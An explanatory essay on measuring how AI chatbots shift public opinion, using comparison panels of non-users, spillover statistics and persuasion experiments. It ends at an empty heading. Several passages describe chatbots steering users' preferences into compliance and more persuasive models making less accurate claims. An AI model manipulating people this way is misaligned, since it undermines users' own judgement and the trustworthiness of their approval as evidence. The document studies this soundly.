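# How AI Influence Reaches People in Unexposed Comparison Panels

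## What an unexposed comparison panel is for, and what it assumes

An unexposed comparison panel is a group of people who avoid artificial intelligence so that researchers can compare their answers with those of people who use it directly, called the exposed group. The comparison is meant to show whether AI systems, especially chatbots, are changing what people believe or value. The panel serves the same purpose as an untreated control group in a medical trial. However, AI can still influence the panel indirectly, because people who never open a chatbot still talk to colleagues who do and read what they write.

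Suppose a chatbot argues for ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank candidates in order of preference, and over some months its users' average support rises to 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure alone does not show whether the chatbot produced the support or opinion was already moving that way, so the developer cannot conclude from it that users weighed the arguments and agreed. A researcher therefore puts the same question to a panel of non-users. A panel average of 4 would suggest that the chatbot raised support by three points, while an average of 7 would suggest that it had no effect. Either conclusion could be wrong, for example because non-users may have reached 7 after being influenced by users.

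### Measuring influence and checking approval

A researcher might want the panel to estimate how far AI has moved opinion. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute defines influence as an AI system convincing people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same user in the same month without the chatbot. The panel stands in for that missing observation.

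The panel can also help check whether users' approval is good evidence of what people value. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes AI alignment as the task of making AI systems reliably do what humans want, and the obvious way to find out what humans want is to ask the systems' users. But if interaction with an AI system shapes preferences, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment*, a system that respects its users and one that has steered them into compliance can both score well on satisfying the preferences users express. One safeguard they propose is to ask whether a person, judging by the preferences they hold at the end, would still endorse the way things went. However, the interaction has helped form those preferences too. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, similarly worries that someone whose ethical deliberation has gone badly may no longer share the standards by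 which others would call it bad. An unexposed panel can judge the outcome by standards that the interaction has not shaped.

To estimate influence, the panel only has to show what users would have answered without AI. Using it to check approval is more demanding because there must be some reason to trust the panel's judgement. People do not judge better merely because they lack a chatbot, and they may know less. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, note that a user who changes their view after receiving accurate information has benefited, and that rewarding models for leaving opinions untouched could stop people from changing their minds when they want to. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change from permissible preference change and from manipulation.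 A gap between users and the panel can show that preferences changed, but judging whether the change was permissible requires evidence about how it came about.

### What researchers have proposed so far

No organisation appears to run a standing panel of people who live without AI and answer questions about values. The design is a proposal, and existing studies supply pieces of it.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose the nearest published scheme in *DeliberationBench*. They argue that an AI system's influence on a user should resemble the influence a deliberative poll would have had. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. The researchers gathered results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants and 65 policy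 proposals in total. They then had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models. About three quarters discussed one of the policy topics, and the rest, as a control group, chatted about travel.

Across the proposals, the AI conversations about policy tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had (p = 0.02 for questions on American politics, p = 0.01 for questions on chatbot policy). The travel group showed no such association. But deliberation among citizens had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same.

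This is a real advance for checking approval, because it compares AI users with people who reasoned among themselves. But it does not supply an unexposed panel, since the travel group talked to the same models as everyone else and nothing kept its members from using chatbots at home. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of one conversation on one topic, and is little help in estimating the effect of months of use. Deliberative polls may also become a worse benchmark over time. Kroner Dale and colleagues want a continual supply of new ones, but these will recruit citizens from a population in which chatbots are common. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 72% of the 1,035 British and American participants recruited online reported using AI frequently or daily.

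Earlier research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or articles to show, used a similar idea. To set a baseline for how users' tastes would drift without steering, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) estimates how they would change under a recommender that picks at random, which approximates having no recommender. The paper acknowledges that these "natural preference shifts" are not the only safe ones, so a method that penalises every departure from them will sometimes penalise a harmless system. Using a panel of non-users as a standard of good judgement has the same weakness, because some differences from the panel are harmless.

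Experiments in which people give up AI come closer to an actual panel of unexposed people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. It measured well-being and social behaviour, not political or moral opinions, and two weeks without a chatbot do not undo its earlier influence on a person. The trial does show that researchers can recruit thousands of people to abstain, at least for a short time and when paid.

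### Two people and an assumption

Statisticians describe the logic of such comparisons with potential outcomes: the answers that a person would give under each possible treatment, of which only one ever comes to light. Take two people, A, who uses the chatbot, and B, who does not. Write z = 1 for using it and z = 0 for not using it, and let Y_B(z_A, z_B) stand for B's answer given what both of them do, with Y_A(z_A, z_B) for A's answer. The chatbot's effect on A, while B abstains, is then

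Y_A(1, 0) − Y_A(0, 0).

The researcher can observe Y_A(1, 0), because A used the chatbot, but not Y_A(0, 0). The researcher therefore uses B's answer in place of Y_A(0, 0). That answer is Y_B(1, 0), which comes from a non-user whose acquaintance is a user.

The substitution requires that B be like A and that A's use of the chatbot make no difference to B, so that Y_B(1, 0) = Y_B(0, 0). The second requirement is the no-interference assumption for two people. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form, in which a person's outcome stays the same if their own treatment does, whatever happens to everyone else's treatment.

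Now let A tell B about ranked-choice voting over lunch. The figures below are invented, on the same scale from 0 to 10.

| | Nobody uses the chatbot | A uses it, B hears nothing | A uses it and talks to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| B's answer | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Gap | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The chatbot moves A by three points whether or not A has lunch with B. After the lunch, though, the researcher sees a gap of one point between A and B, and would conclude that the chatbot had little effect even though it had affected both of them.

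A field experiment by the political scientist David Nickerson, which Aronow and colleagues describe, had almost this structure. In homes with two registered voters, canvassers asked whoever opened the door either to vote or to recycle. A third set of homes received no visit. Nickerson could then compare turnout among the housemates who had not come to the door. Any difference in their turnout between the voting and recycling homes would have had to pass through the home. The design therefore measures the kind of influence, like the lunch conversation, that an ordinary comparison assumes is absent.

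Statisticians have long known about this problem. David Cox discussed it in his 1958 book on planning experiments. Farm plots are a natural example, since fertiliser can wash from one plot into the next. In 1980 Donald Rubin made the absence of interference part of what he called the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. The other part, that the treatment has no hidden versions, is already hard to meet for something as varied as "using AI". In 2006 Michael Sobel used an American experiment that offered families vouchers to move out of poor neighbourhoods to show that standard estimates lose their usual meaning when participants affect one another. In 2008 Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran, who studied vaccines, defined separate effects for a person's own treatment and for the treatment of those around them. They proposed estimating both by varying the share of people treated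 from group to group, a share now called the saturation.

### Total effect, contamination and the no-AI baseline

With many people in place of A and B, the same quantities become averages. A group's no-AI baseline is the average answer it would have given had nobody been exposed to the AI: neither its own members nor anyone they might have heard from. Let E be the exposed group's observed average and E₀ its no-AI baseline, and let P and P₀ be the same quantities for the panel. The total effect is

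τ = E − E₀,

and the contamination, also called the spillover effect on controls, is

s = P − P₀.

If A and B in the last column of the table stood for whole groups, τ would be 3 and s would be 2. The total effect covers everything AI did to the users, including what they picked up from one another. Neither baseline is observable once AI is widely used, because both refer to a world where nobody has it. The no-interference assumption sets s to zero, which makes the panel's observed average equal to its baseline.

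Contamination can also be negative. Aronow and colleagues recount an experiment in Kenya by Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro, who chose villages at random and gave about 400 dollars to half the households in each. Three years later, recipients were consuming 235 dollars' worth of goods a month and their neighbours 188, against 217 in villages that had received nothing. The transfer seems to have raised consumption by 47 dollars if recipients are compared with their neighbours, but by only 18 if they are compared with the untouched villages. Judging by the untouched villages, the neighbours were consuming 29 dollars less than they would have without the transfers, so comparing recipients with them overstates the benefit. Something similar would happen with opinion if non-users turned against a view because AI users kept pressing it on them.

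### Noncompliance, interference and selection

Three different faults can spoil the panel's answer, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Noncompliance means that B agrees to stay off the chatbot but uses it anyway, so the record shows z_B = 0 when the true value is 1. The deactivation trial addressed this with a browser extension that blocked 36 AI service addresses and monitored for violations.

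Under interference, B's record is accurate and B has kept the promise, but second-hand exposure has still changed B's answer, either through A or through a text that A wrote with AI. A browser extension cannot block what A tells B. Official thresholds may also miss this route. The manipulation level that Google DeepMind (2026) added to its safety framework covers models that could change beliefs in direct interactions between humans and AI, but not what users then tell other people.

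Selection means that the panel differed from the users before any AI arrived, so P₀ and E₀ were never equal. People who avoid chatbots may be older, more distrustful of technology, or in different kinds of work. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) ran this risk when it compared Reddit users who had taken up AI companions with Reddit users who had used no AI assistant or chatbot. The researchers gave each control user a made-up starting date so that they could compare both groups before and after. This helps account for trends that affect all of Reddit, but it does not guarantee that the two groups would have fared alike without AI companions. Comparisons among users have the same problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a four-week study by Fang and colleagues did not randomise how heavily people used a chatbot, so the link between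 heavier use and changes in the users does not establish that the use caused the changes.

Random assignment prevents selection bias because both groups come from the same pool, so their no-AI baselines differ only by chance. But the comparison covers only people in that pool. The deactivation trial screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and randomised 2,895, all of whom had said they would give up AI for 40 dollars a week. Its two groups are comparable, but they don't represent people who would refuse that offer.

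The coin toss determines only who is asked to abstain. B can still cheat, and still shares a home and an office with A. Randomising person by person may even make interference worse, since it tends to put friends and housemates in different groups.

*Causal Identification under Interference* (Owusu and Avila Márquez, 2026) states the conditions formally. Without interference, a comparison needs only to be free of hidden differences between the groups, but under interference each person's treatment must also be independent of everyone else's. A separate coin toss for each person meets this condition, and the comparison then recovers an average direct effect, which is the difference a person's own use makes while other people's use stays the same. Where chatbots are widely used, that effect could be close to zero even if AI had greatly changed the whole society.

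The problem is worse without random assignment, because people often adopt things at the same time. Owusu and Avila Márquez ran a simulation modelled on a study of temporary-agency jobs in Italy, with a true direct effect of 0.18. The average bias was zero when workers took these jobs independently, but 0.158, almost as large as the effect, when a strong regional shock affected many workers' choices at once. AI adoption is plausibly closer to the regional-shock case, since a firm or university tends to introduce a chatbot for everybody in the same month.

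## What a contaminated comparison actually estimates

Suppose researchers ask people how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that their country should adopt ranked-choice voting. Without AI, the people who now use a chatbot and the comparison panel would both have averaged 50. The users instead average 62, so the chatbot has raised their agreement by 12 points. The panel averages 55 because some of the chatbot's arguments have reached its members through friends and newspapers. The researchers can observe only the 62 and the 55, so they find a gap of 7 points.

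### Two effects in one number

Rearranging the definitions of the total effect, τ, and the contamination, s, gives each group's observed average:

E = E₀ + τ

P = P₀ + s

Subtracting the panel's average from the users' average gives

E − P = (E₀ − P₀) + (τ − s).

If the no-AI baselines are equal, the first bracket is zero and

E − P = τ − s.

In the example, the gap is 62 − 55 = 7 points, which equals the total effect minus the contamination, 12 − 5. The researchers know the gap but not the total effect or the contamination. The gap would also be 7 if the total effect were 7 with no contamination, if the total effect were 20 with contamination of 13, or if the chatbot left its users' opinions unchanged but lowered non-users' support by 7 points.

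Sobel warned in his 2006 paper on housing vouchers, *What Do Randomized Studies of Housing Mobility Demonstrate?*, that a researcher who mistakes this difference between two effects for the effect of the treatment could easily conclude that the treatment helps when it harms everyone. Suppose AI lowers users' scores on a test of factual knowledge by 2 points and non-users' scores by 6, because non-users keep meeting AI-written falsehoods and have no quick way to check them. Users then score 4 points higher than non-users, and AI appears to have made people better informed.

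### Comparing changes instead of levels

When people choose whether to use AI, users and non-users may well differ at baseline. Researchers then often use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed between two surveys. In *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, Mealli and Viviens (2026) work out what this method estimates when anyone in the study may influence anyone else.

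Their main assumption is a version of parallel trends: had nobody received the treatment, both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount. Call that amount d, and let E₁ and P₁ be the averages in a survey taken before the AI arrived. The later averages are then

E = E₁ + d + τ

P = P₁ + d + s

and the difference between the two changes is

(E − E₁) − (P − P₁) = τ − s.

The method removes the original difference between the groups and their shared trend, but not the contamination. Suppose users averaged 48 and the panel 42 before the chatbot appeared, and opinion would have risen by 2 points in both groups without the chatbot. If τ is 12 and s is 5, users end at 62 and the panel at 49. Subtracting the initial gap of 6 from the final gap of 13 gives an estimate of 7, which is 5 points below the true effect.

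The calculation also requires that the treatment did not affect anyone's answers in the first survey. A panel recruited today cannot easily meet this condition, since its members have lived among chatbot users for years. Difference-in-differences would then measure, at best, how much the two groups have diverged since recruitment.

Mealli and Viviens illustrate the problem with David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. Card and Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before and after the rise. Average employment, in full-time equivalents, went from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. The difference between the changes is 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 workers per restaurant, and Card and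 Krueger concluded that the higher minimum wage had increased employment.

Most of the 2.75 comes from the fall in Pennsylvania's employment. If some Pennsylvanians crossed the border to earn the higher wage, New Jersey's policy may have helped cause that fall. The 2.75 would then be the effect on New Jersey minus the effect on Pennsylvania, and the policy could have reduced employment in both states. Mealli and Viviens do not claim that it did, only that the comparison cannot rule this out. Treating 0.59 as the effect on New Jersey and −2.16 as the effect on Pennsylvania would require the further assumption that employment in both states would have stayed the same without the policy.

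### Attenuation, inflation and reversal

Contamination shrinks the gap, as researchers often expect, whenever the panel moves part of the way in the users' direction. The identity also allows other results. In each case below, the chatbot has raised users' agreement from 50 to 62, and only the panel's response differs.

| What happens to the panel | s | Panel's average | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
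| Nothing reaches it | 0 | 50 | 12 |
| It moves part of the way | 5 | 55 | 7 |
| It moves just as far | 12 | 62 | 0 |
| It moves further than the users | 15 | 65 | −3 |
| It reacts against the view | −3 | 47 | 15 |

The estimated effect should shrink, or attenuate, when the panel receives a diluted version of what the users receive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an employee who shares AI-generated templates with colleagues in the control group. The colleagues' work improves, and the AI tool appears less useful than it is. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) makes a similar argument about a field experiment on a platform that learns from all its users' behaviour. The treated users' behaviour affects later recommendations to the control group, which is therefore partly exposed to the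 intervention. According to the paper, the treated users could alter the system only to a limited extent because they made up just 10% of users. Chatbot studies can't assume that the exposed group is so small, because frequent chatbot users already form the majority in some online samples.

Underestimating an effect is the dangerous mistake when researchers are looking for a harmful influence, although it is often the cautious one in a drug trial, where it makes a company less likely to sell a useless medicine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks from AI, warns that control participants who are allowed ordinary internet access may now encounter AI in search engines and online text. If that help improves their performance, the AI-assisted group's measured advantage shrinks and the model looks safer than it is.

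The comparison inflates the chatbot's influence when the panel moves in the opposite direction from users. Suppose non-users' agreement with ranked-choice voting drops by 3 points because they come to associate it with chatbots and their enthusiasts. If users' agreement rises by 12 points, the gap is 12 − (−3) = 15, which exaggerates the chatbot's influence on its users by a quarter.

Panel members may also respond to knowing their role in the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes control participants who become discouraged because they lack the AI tool, which inflates its apparent benefit, and others who work harder to prove they can do without it, which reduces that benefit. Those examples concern effort at work, but people recruited as "the ones who don't use AI" might well answer questions about values with that identity in mind.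 This would affect the comparison in the same way as any other contamination, even though no AI-shaped idea had reached them.

The gap changes sign if contamination exceeds the total effect on users. A chatbot might present the case for ranked-choice voting along with several objections, leaving its users moderately favourable. Their friends in the panel then hear only the favourable part, from someone they trust, and become more favourable than the users. If support is 65 in the panel and 62 among users, the chatbot appears to have reduced support, even though it raised support in both groups.

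To interpret the gap, researchers therefore need some prior knowledge of how the panel responded. Mealli and Viviens show that if s is zero or positive, the true effect is at least as large as the estimate. If the panel moved no further than the users in either direction, the estimate has the right sign. In their example, a new mine pollutes the air. People who live further away may breathe some of the pollution, but can reasonably be assumed to suffer less than those next to the mine. Influence on opinions does not reliably weaken in this way as it spreads, because a retelling can be more persuasive than the original or provoke a reaction that the original did not.

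### Influence among users

Users also influence one another, and this affects what the gap means. Vazquez-Bare (2023), in *Identification and estimation of spillover effects in randomized experiments*, analyses the difference in averages when people within a group, such as a household, can affect each other. In the notation used here, the total effect on users has two parts. Let a be the effect of a person's own use when nobody around them uses AI, and b the average additional effect of other people's use on users. Then τ = a + b, and

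E − P = a + b − s.

Both b and s are averages over people with different numbers of users around them, weighted by how common each situation is.

If other people's use affects users and non-users equally, b and s cancel and the gap equals a. Suppose that 7 of the users' 12 points came from their own conversations with the chatbot and 5 from hearing other users talk, and that the panel also gained 5 points from hearing users talk. The observed gap of 7 is then the correct estimate of the effect of a person's own use, but it is 5 points too low as an estimate of AI's total effect on users' opinions. Someone deciding whether to install the chatbot might want the gap, but someone studying how AI has changed a society needs both the users' 12-point change and the panel's 5-point change.

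There is no general reason for b and s to be equal. Users who have already heard an argument from the chatbot may gain little from hearing it again from a colleague, while a non-user would be hearing it for the first time. Vazquez-Bare shows that knowing the sign of every direct and spillover effect is not enough to determine the sign of the gap. For example, if a = 3, b = 1 and s = 6, all three are positive but the gap is −2.

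Real data can come close to this. An earlier version of the paper, Vazquez-Bare (2019), reanalyses an experiment in Bogotá that paid families when their children attended school. The programme selected individual children at random rather than households, so a child who was not selected might have a sibling who was. Among 504 children in households with three registered siblings, attendance differed by only 0.6 percentage points between children in the programme and the rest. A researcher who saw only this difference would conclude that the payments had failed.

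Vazquez-Bare then grouped the children by how many of their siblings were in the programme, and compared each group with children in households where nobody took part. When only one child in a household took part, that child's attendance rose by an estimated 16.4 points. Children outside the programme gained almost as much, 14.6 points if one sibling took part and 14.0 if two did. When all three siblings took part, each gained about 11.3 points. The payments seem to have raised attendance throughout these families, perhaps by easing a shortage of money or by persuading parents that school mattered. The simple comparison therefore subtracted the gain among children outside the programme from the gain among those in it.

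The mistake came to light because some households had no child in the programme. The analysis assumes that the programme did not affect these households through other families, which is plausible for payments to particular households. Few people today could serve the same purpose in a study of AI, because they would have to be free of AI's influence through neighbours, employers and the news as well as through their own family.

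### Why a second panel leaves the problem in place

Researchers who have no untouched group might compare several panels to reveal the contamination. In *Learning About Treatment Effects in Panels Under Unknown Interference*, Wei (2026) shows that such comparisons cannot determine one quantity, however many panels they include.

Take one panel of office workers whose colleagues use chatbots, and another of retired people who know few users. Assume again that all the groups would have had the same average without AI. The office workers now average 55 and the retired people 52, while the chatbot's users average 62. With s₁ for the contamination of the office workers and s₂ for that of the retired people, the two comparisons are

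62 − 55 = 7 = τ − s₁

62 − 52 = 10 = τ − s₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives s₁ − s₂ = 3. So the researchers have learned from the second panel that AI moved the office workers' average 3 points further upwards than the retired people's. But there are still three unknowns and only two equations. The table gives three of the many possible solutions.

| | Baseline 50 | Baseline 40 | Baseline 62 |
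|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect on users, τ | 12 | 22 | 0 |
| Contamination of office workers, s₁ | 5 | 15 | −7 |
| Contamination of retired people, s₂ | 2 | 12 | −10 |
| Gap between users and office workers | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gap between users and retired people | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the first column, AI moved everyone somewhat in favour of ranked-choice voting. In the second, it moved everyone much further in favour. In the third, it had no effect on users and turned both panels against the idea. Each column produces the same three averages: 62, 55 and 52.

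The columns differ by a common shift. In any solution, a researcher can add the same amount δ to the total effect and to every panel's contamination without changing the gaps, because (τ + δ) − (s + δ) = τ − s. Combining the panels does not help, because it may yield another equation but adds no data. Weighting the two panels equally gives 62 − 53.5 = 8.5, which is τ − ½s₁ − ½s₂. Adding δ to τ, s₁ and s₂ leaves this result unchanged, since it adds one δ and subtracts two halves of δ. Wei proves the same for any number of comparison groups and any weights that add up to one.

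A third panel would add one equation but also one unknown, its own contamination. Larger samples would reduce the sampling error in the 7 and the 10, but they could make the result more misleading, because a large enough study could report a narrow margin of error around 7 when the true effect is 12. Agreement between panels is also weak evidence that they are uncontaminated. If the office workers and the retired people had both averaged 55, AI might have reached neither group, or it might have contaminated both equally.

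If we knew that one panel was uncontaminated, we could determine τ. For example, if s₂ were zero, τ would be 10, but the three averages can't show that s₂ is zero. Information about s₂ has to come from elsewhere, such as evidence about what the retired people read and whom they talk to, or limits on how large the contamination could plausibly be. Wei goes on to use limits of this kind.

### When everyone is equally affected

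As AI-shaped ideas spread, the panel may move as far as the users. In the running example, both groups would then average 62. The total effect would still be 12 points, but the gap between the groups would be zero.

Epidemiologists have met this problem too. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) argued that the usual methods, which compare sick people with healthy people or follow individuals over time, fail to detect a cause to which a whole population is equally exposed. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, such studies would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only differences in susceptibility would remain to explain who fell ill. Rose also pointed to Scotland, where the water supply is soft everywhere and local death rates from heart disease showed no relation to water hardness. Across the United Kingdom, where hardness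 varies widely, there was a correlation of 0.67 between harder water and fewer deaths.

A study of opinion could go wrong in the same way. If AI had raised support for ranked-choice voting across a country, a survey would still find that some people supported it more than others, perhaps because they were younger or more interested in politics. Researchers might then attribute the rise to youth or political interest, when these traits only made people more receptive to AI influence that had reached everyone.

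In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper, Marmot notes that one way to detect the effect of smoking in a population where everyone smokes the same amount would be to compare it with a population that smokes little. Researchers traditionally distrust such comparisons because the populations may differ in many other ways. For AI, the other population could be a country where few people use chatbots, or the same country some years ago. The other country might have different politics, and opinion in the same country might have changed without AI. Still, these comparisons can reveal a change that comparing users with their neighbours would miss.

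### What agreement between users and the panel may mean

If users and the panel both average 62, a developer cannot conclude that the chatbot left its users' judgement undistorted, even though people on the panel do not use it. Opinion might have reached 62 without any AI, in which case both τ and s are zero. But the chatbot might also have given users a one-sided case that they repeated to everyone they knew, raising both groups from 50 to 62 together.

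Both groups may also have reached the view for good reasons. Suppose several cities adopted ranked-choice voting with encouraging results, and most people who learned of the results became more favourable to it. If they learned of them from ordinary news reports, AI had no effect. If the chatbot told its users and the users told their friends, AI caused the entire rise in both groups. The panel would then be fully contaminated, even though everyone had learned something true.

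People can therefore have good reasons for their views whether AI influenced none of them or all of them. A 12-point gain enters the calculation of τ and s the same way whether it came from a sound argument or from constant repetition. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the claims people heard were accurate, whether panel members can explain why they changed their minds, and whether they reconsider when they hear the opposing case.

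Contamination is not in itself corruption, because sound arguments spread from person to person as bad ones do, and a society where sound arguments didn't spread would be worse off. The estimate of influence is the same whether the panel gained its points by learning or by imitation.

It matters a great deal, though, when the panel is meant to check whether users' approval deserves trust. Panel members who merely adopted their friends' opinion add nothing to the users' approval. Agreement from members who considered the argument and could have rejected it still has some weight, because they did not hear it from a system that may have adapted its case to each listener.

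## Conversation: how users pass ideas to people who do not use AI

A's lunch conversation with B about ranked-choice voting was part of a four-step process: the chatbot changes A's view, A tells B, B accepts the view, and B tells C, who may not know any chatbot users. The first step isn't always needed, since A might repeat a striking claim without believing it.

Research on this route predates chatbots. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied how voters in an Ohio county made up their minds during the 1940 presidential election. They suggested that ideas often passed from radio and newspapers to "opinion leaders", and from them to people who followed politics less closely. Communication researchers call this two-step flow. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can answer each user's objections, but a user who passes its ideas on to someone else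 can't easily answer that person's objections in the same way.

### What the chatbot does to its user

The first step, in which AI changes the user's opinion, is the best measured. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. Among participants who talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

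*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that suggest an effect of about 13 points on ten British policy questions. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

These figures measure the effect of a single determined attempt at persuasion. Everyday chatbots mostly are not instructed to persuade users to support a particular policy, so a typical conversation probably has a smaller effect. But everyday users come back for months, and neither set of experiments measured the effect of repeated conversations.

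Users may also pass on false claims they learned from AI. In the 2025 experiments, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### What users repeat

The persuasion experiments did not track what participants later told their families. Some evidence comes from settings where AI helps people write to one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports on group discussions in which an AI suggested messages that participants could send. When they used a suggestion, they sent it unchanged 96.3% of the time. But between 18% and 26% of participants, depending on the kind of assistance, used no suggestions, and more than 70% used them for fewer than half of their messages. A few heavy users therefore supplied much of the AI-written text that the group read.

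Someone who receives forwarded chatbot text gets the chatbot's argument intact but not the back-and-forth. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people's views by 6.1 points, about two thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. A non-user who received such a message from a friend might read it less carefully than a paid participant, or might take it more seriously because of who sent it.

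A user who passes on a chatbot's argument in conversation has to summarise it, which probably weakens its persuasive effect further. In the 2026 experiments, elite debaters wrote replies averaging 54 words and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies, and a user is unlikely to repeat more than two or three points in conversation.

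Studying the AI's arguments did not help the championship debaters much either. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any moment in their earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% CI −0.5 to 2.5). If they gained so little, an ordinary user who half remembers a chatbot's case probably argues about as well as anyone else.

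A chatbot may also change how its user talks to other people. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, asked 83 students whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each student discussed the question with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or gave both sides. They then discussed it by text with a person who disagreed at first and gradually moved towards consensus.

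Of the people who used the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their stated position, compared with 33% for the reinforcing chatbot, which agreed with everything users said, and 31% for the balanced one. Users of the opposing chatbot also agreed with their human partner least often, in 31% of their exchanges, compared with 49% for users of the reinforcing chatbot. People whose minds a chatbot has just changed may therefore argue harder for their new view than people whose chatbot agreed with them. The evidence for this is weak, because the 502 exchanges came from only 83 people and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

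### Whether listeners change their minds

The next step, a change in non-users' opinions after they talk with people who use AI, matters most for the panel. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured it directly. The study by Song and colleagues comes closest, since its participants talked with a person right after talking with a chatbot. But the person was a research assistant following a script, and nobody measured whether the research assistant's opinion changed.

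How much ordinary people persuade others without AI gives a rough idea of the effect to expect from conversation. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also paid 132 British adults, chosen to represent the population, to argue for set positions in text chats with strangers. These adults moved their listeners by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 6.1). The AI's effect was 8.2 points larger, for a total of about 13.

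Suppose every chatbot user has had one such conversation with the AI, and every panel member has had one with an ordinary person arguing the same case. The total effect on users, τ, is then 12.9 points, and the contamination of the panel, s, is 4.7 points. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of 8.2 points and underestimate the chatbot's effect by more than a third. If only one panel member in four had the conversation, contamination would average about 1.2 points and the gap would be 11.7. The size of the underestimate therefore depends heavily on how often users raise the subject, which none of these experiments measured.

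Earlier models had a smaller lead over people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. Most of those studies used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-4. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) found that 200 people who discussed civil policy in Hebrew changed their opinions by similar amounts whether they talked to a human or an AI. If a friend is as persuasive as the chatbot, one conversation with the friend can close the whole gap between users and the panel. As models become more persuasive than people, the gap would widen even if users talked to non-users as much as before.

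### Partisan news and people who did not watch it

In *No Need to Watch* (2018), James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain tested whether the effects of partisan television news spread through conversation to people who had not watched it. Their experiment had 575 participants. Some watched about 12 minutes of partisan news and then gave their opinions without discussing it. Others joined discussion groups of about four, in which roughly half had watched. Each group contained supporters of either one party or both. A further 37 people served as controls and neither watched nor took part in a discussion.

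People who watched alone shifted their opinions by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the controls. People who had not watched, but had talked with fellow partisans who had, shifted by 1.74 points, almost twice as far. In the mixed groups, non-watchers shifted by 0.42 points. The table shows what a researcher would have concluded about the programme by comparing people who watched alone with each group of non-watchers.

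| Comparison group | Its own movement | Apparent effect of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 0 | 0.88 |
| Non-watchers in mixed groups | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Non-watchers among fellow partisans | 1.74 | −0.86 |

If the mixed groups were used as the panel, the programme would appear to have about half its real effect. In the like-minded groups, contamination exceeds the total effect, so the programme would appear to have pushed its viewers in the opposite direction.

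However, the 1.74 points may not all come from the programme. People who already agree often grow more extreme when they talk among themselves, even if nobody brings new information. The experiment could not separate the two influences because every discussion group included someone who had watched. Suppose that like-minded groups without any watchers would have moved by 1.2 points. The programme would then account for only 0.54 of the 1.74 points, and would have affected non-watchers less than watchers.

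The small control group adds a second uncertainty. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 37 people would have a margin of error of about half a point. All three estimates rely on that average, so an error in it would make them all too high or all too low. The 1.32-point difference between like-minded and mixed groups is a firmer finding because it does not depend on the controls. It shows that whom non-watchers discussed politics with made a large difference to their final views.

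The experiment gives good reason to think that second-hand exposure to AI isn't necessarily weaker than direct use, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. Partisan news gives its viewers a common cause with fellow partisans, and the researchers put people in a room to talk about it, whereas chatbot users may never mention what they read.

### Television in Fiji

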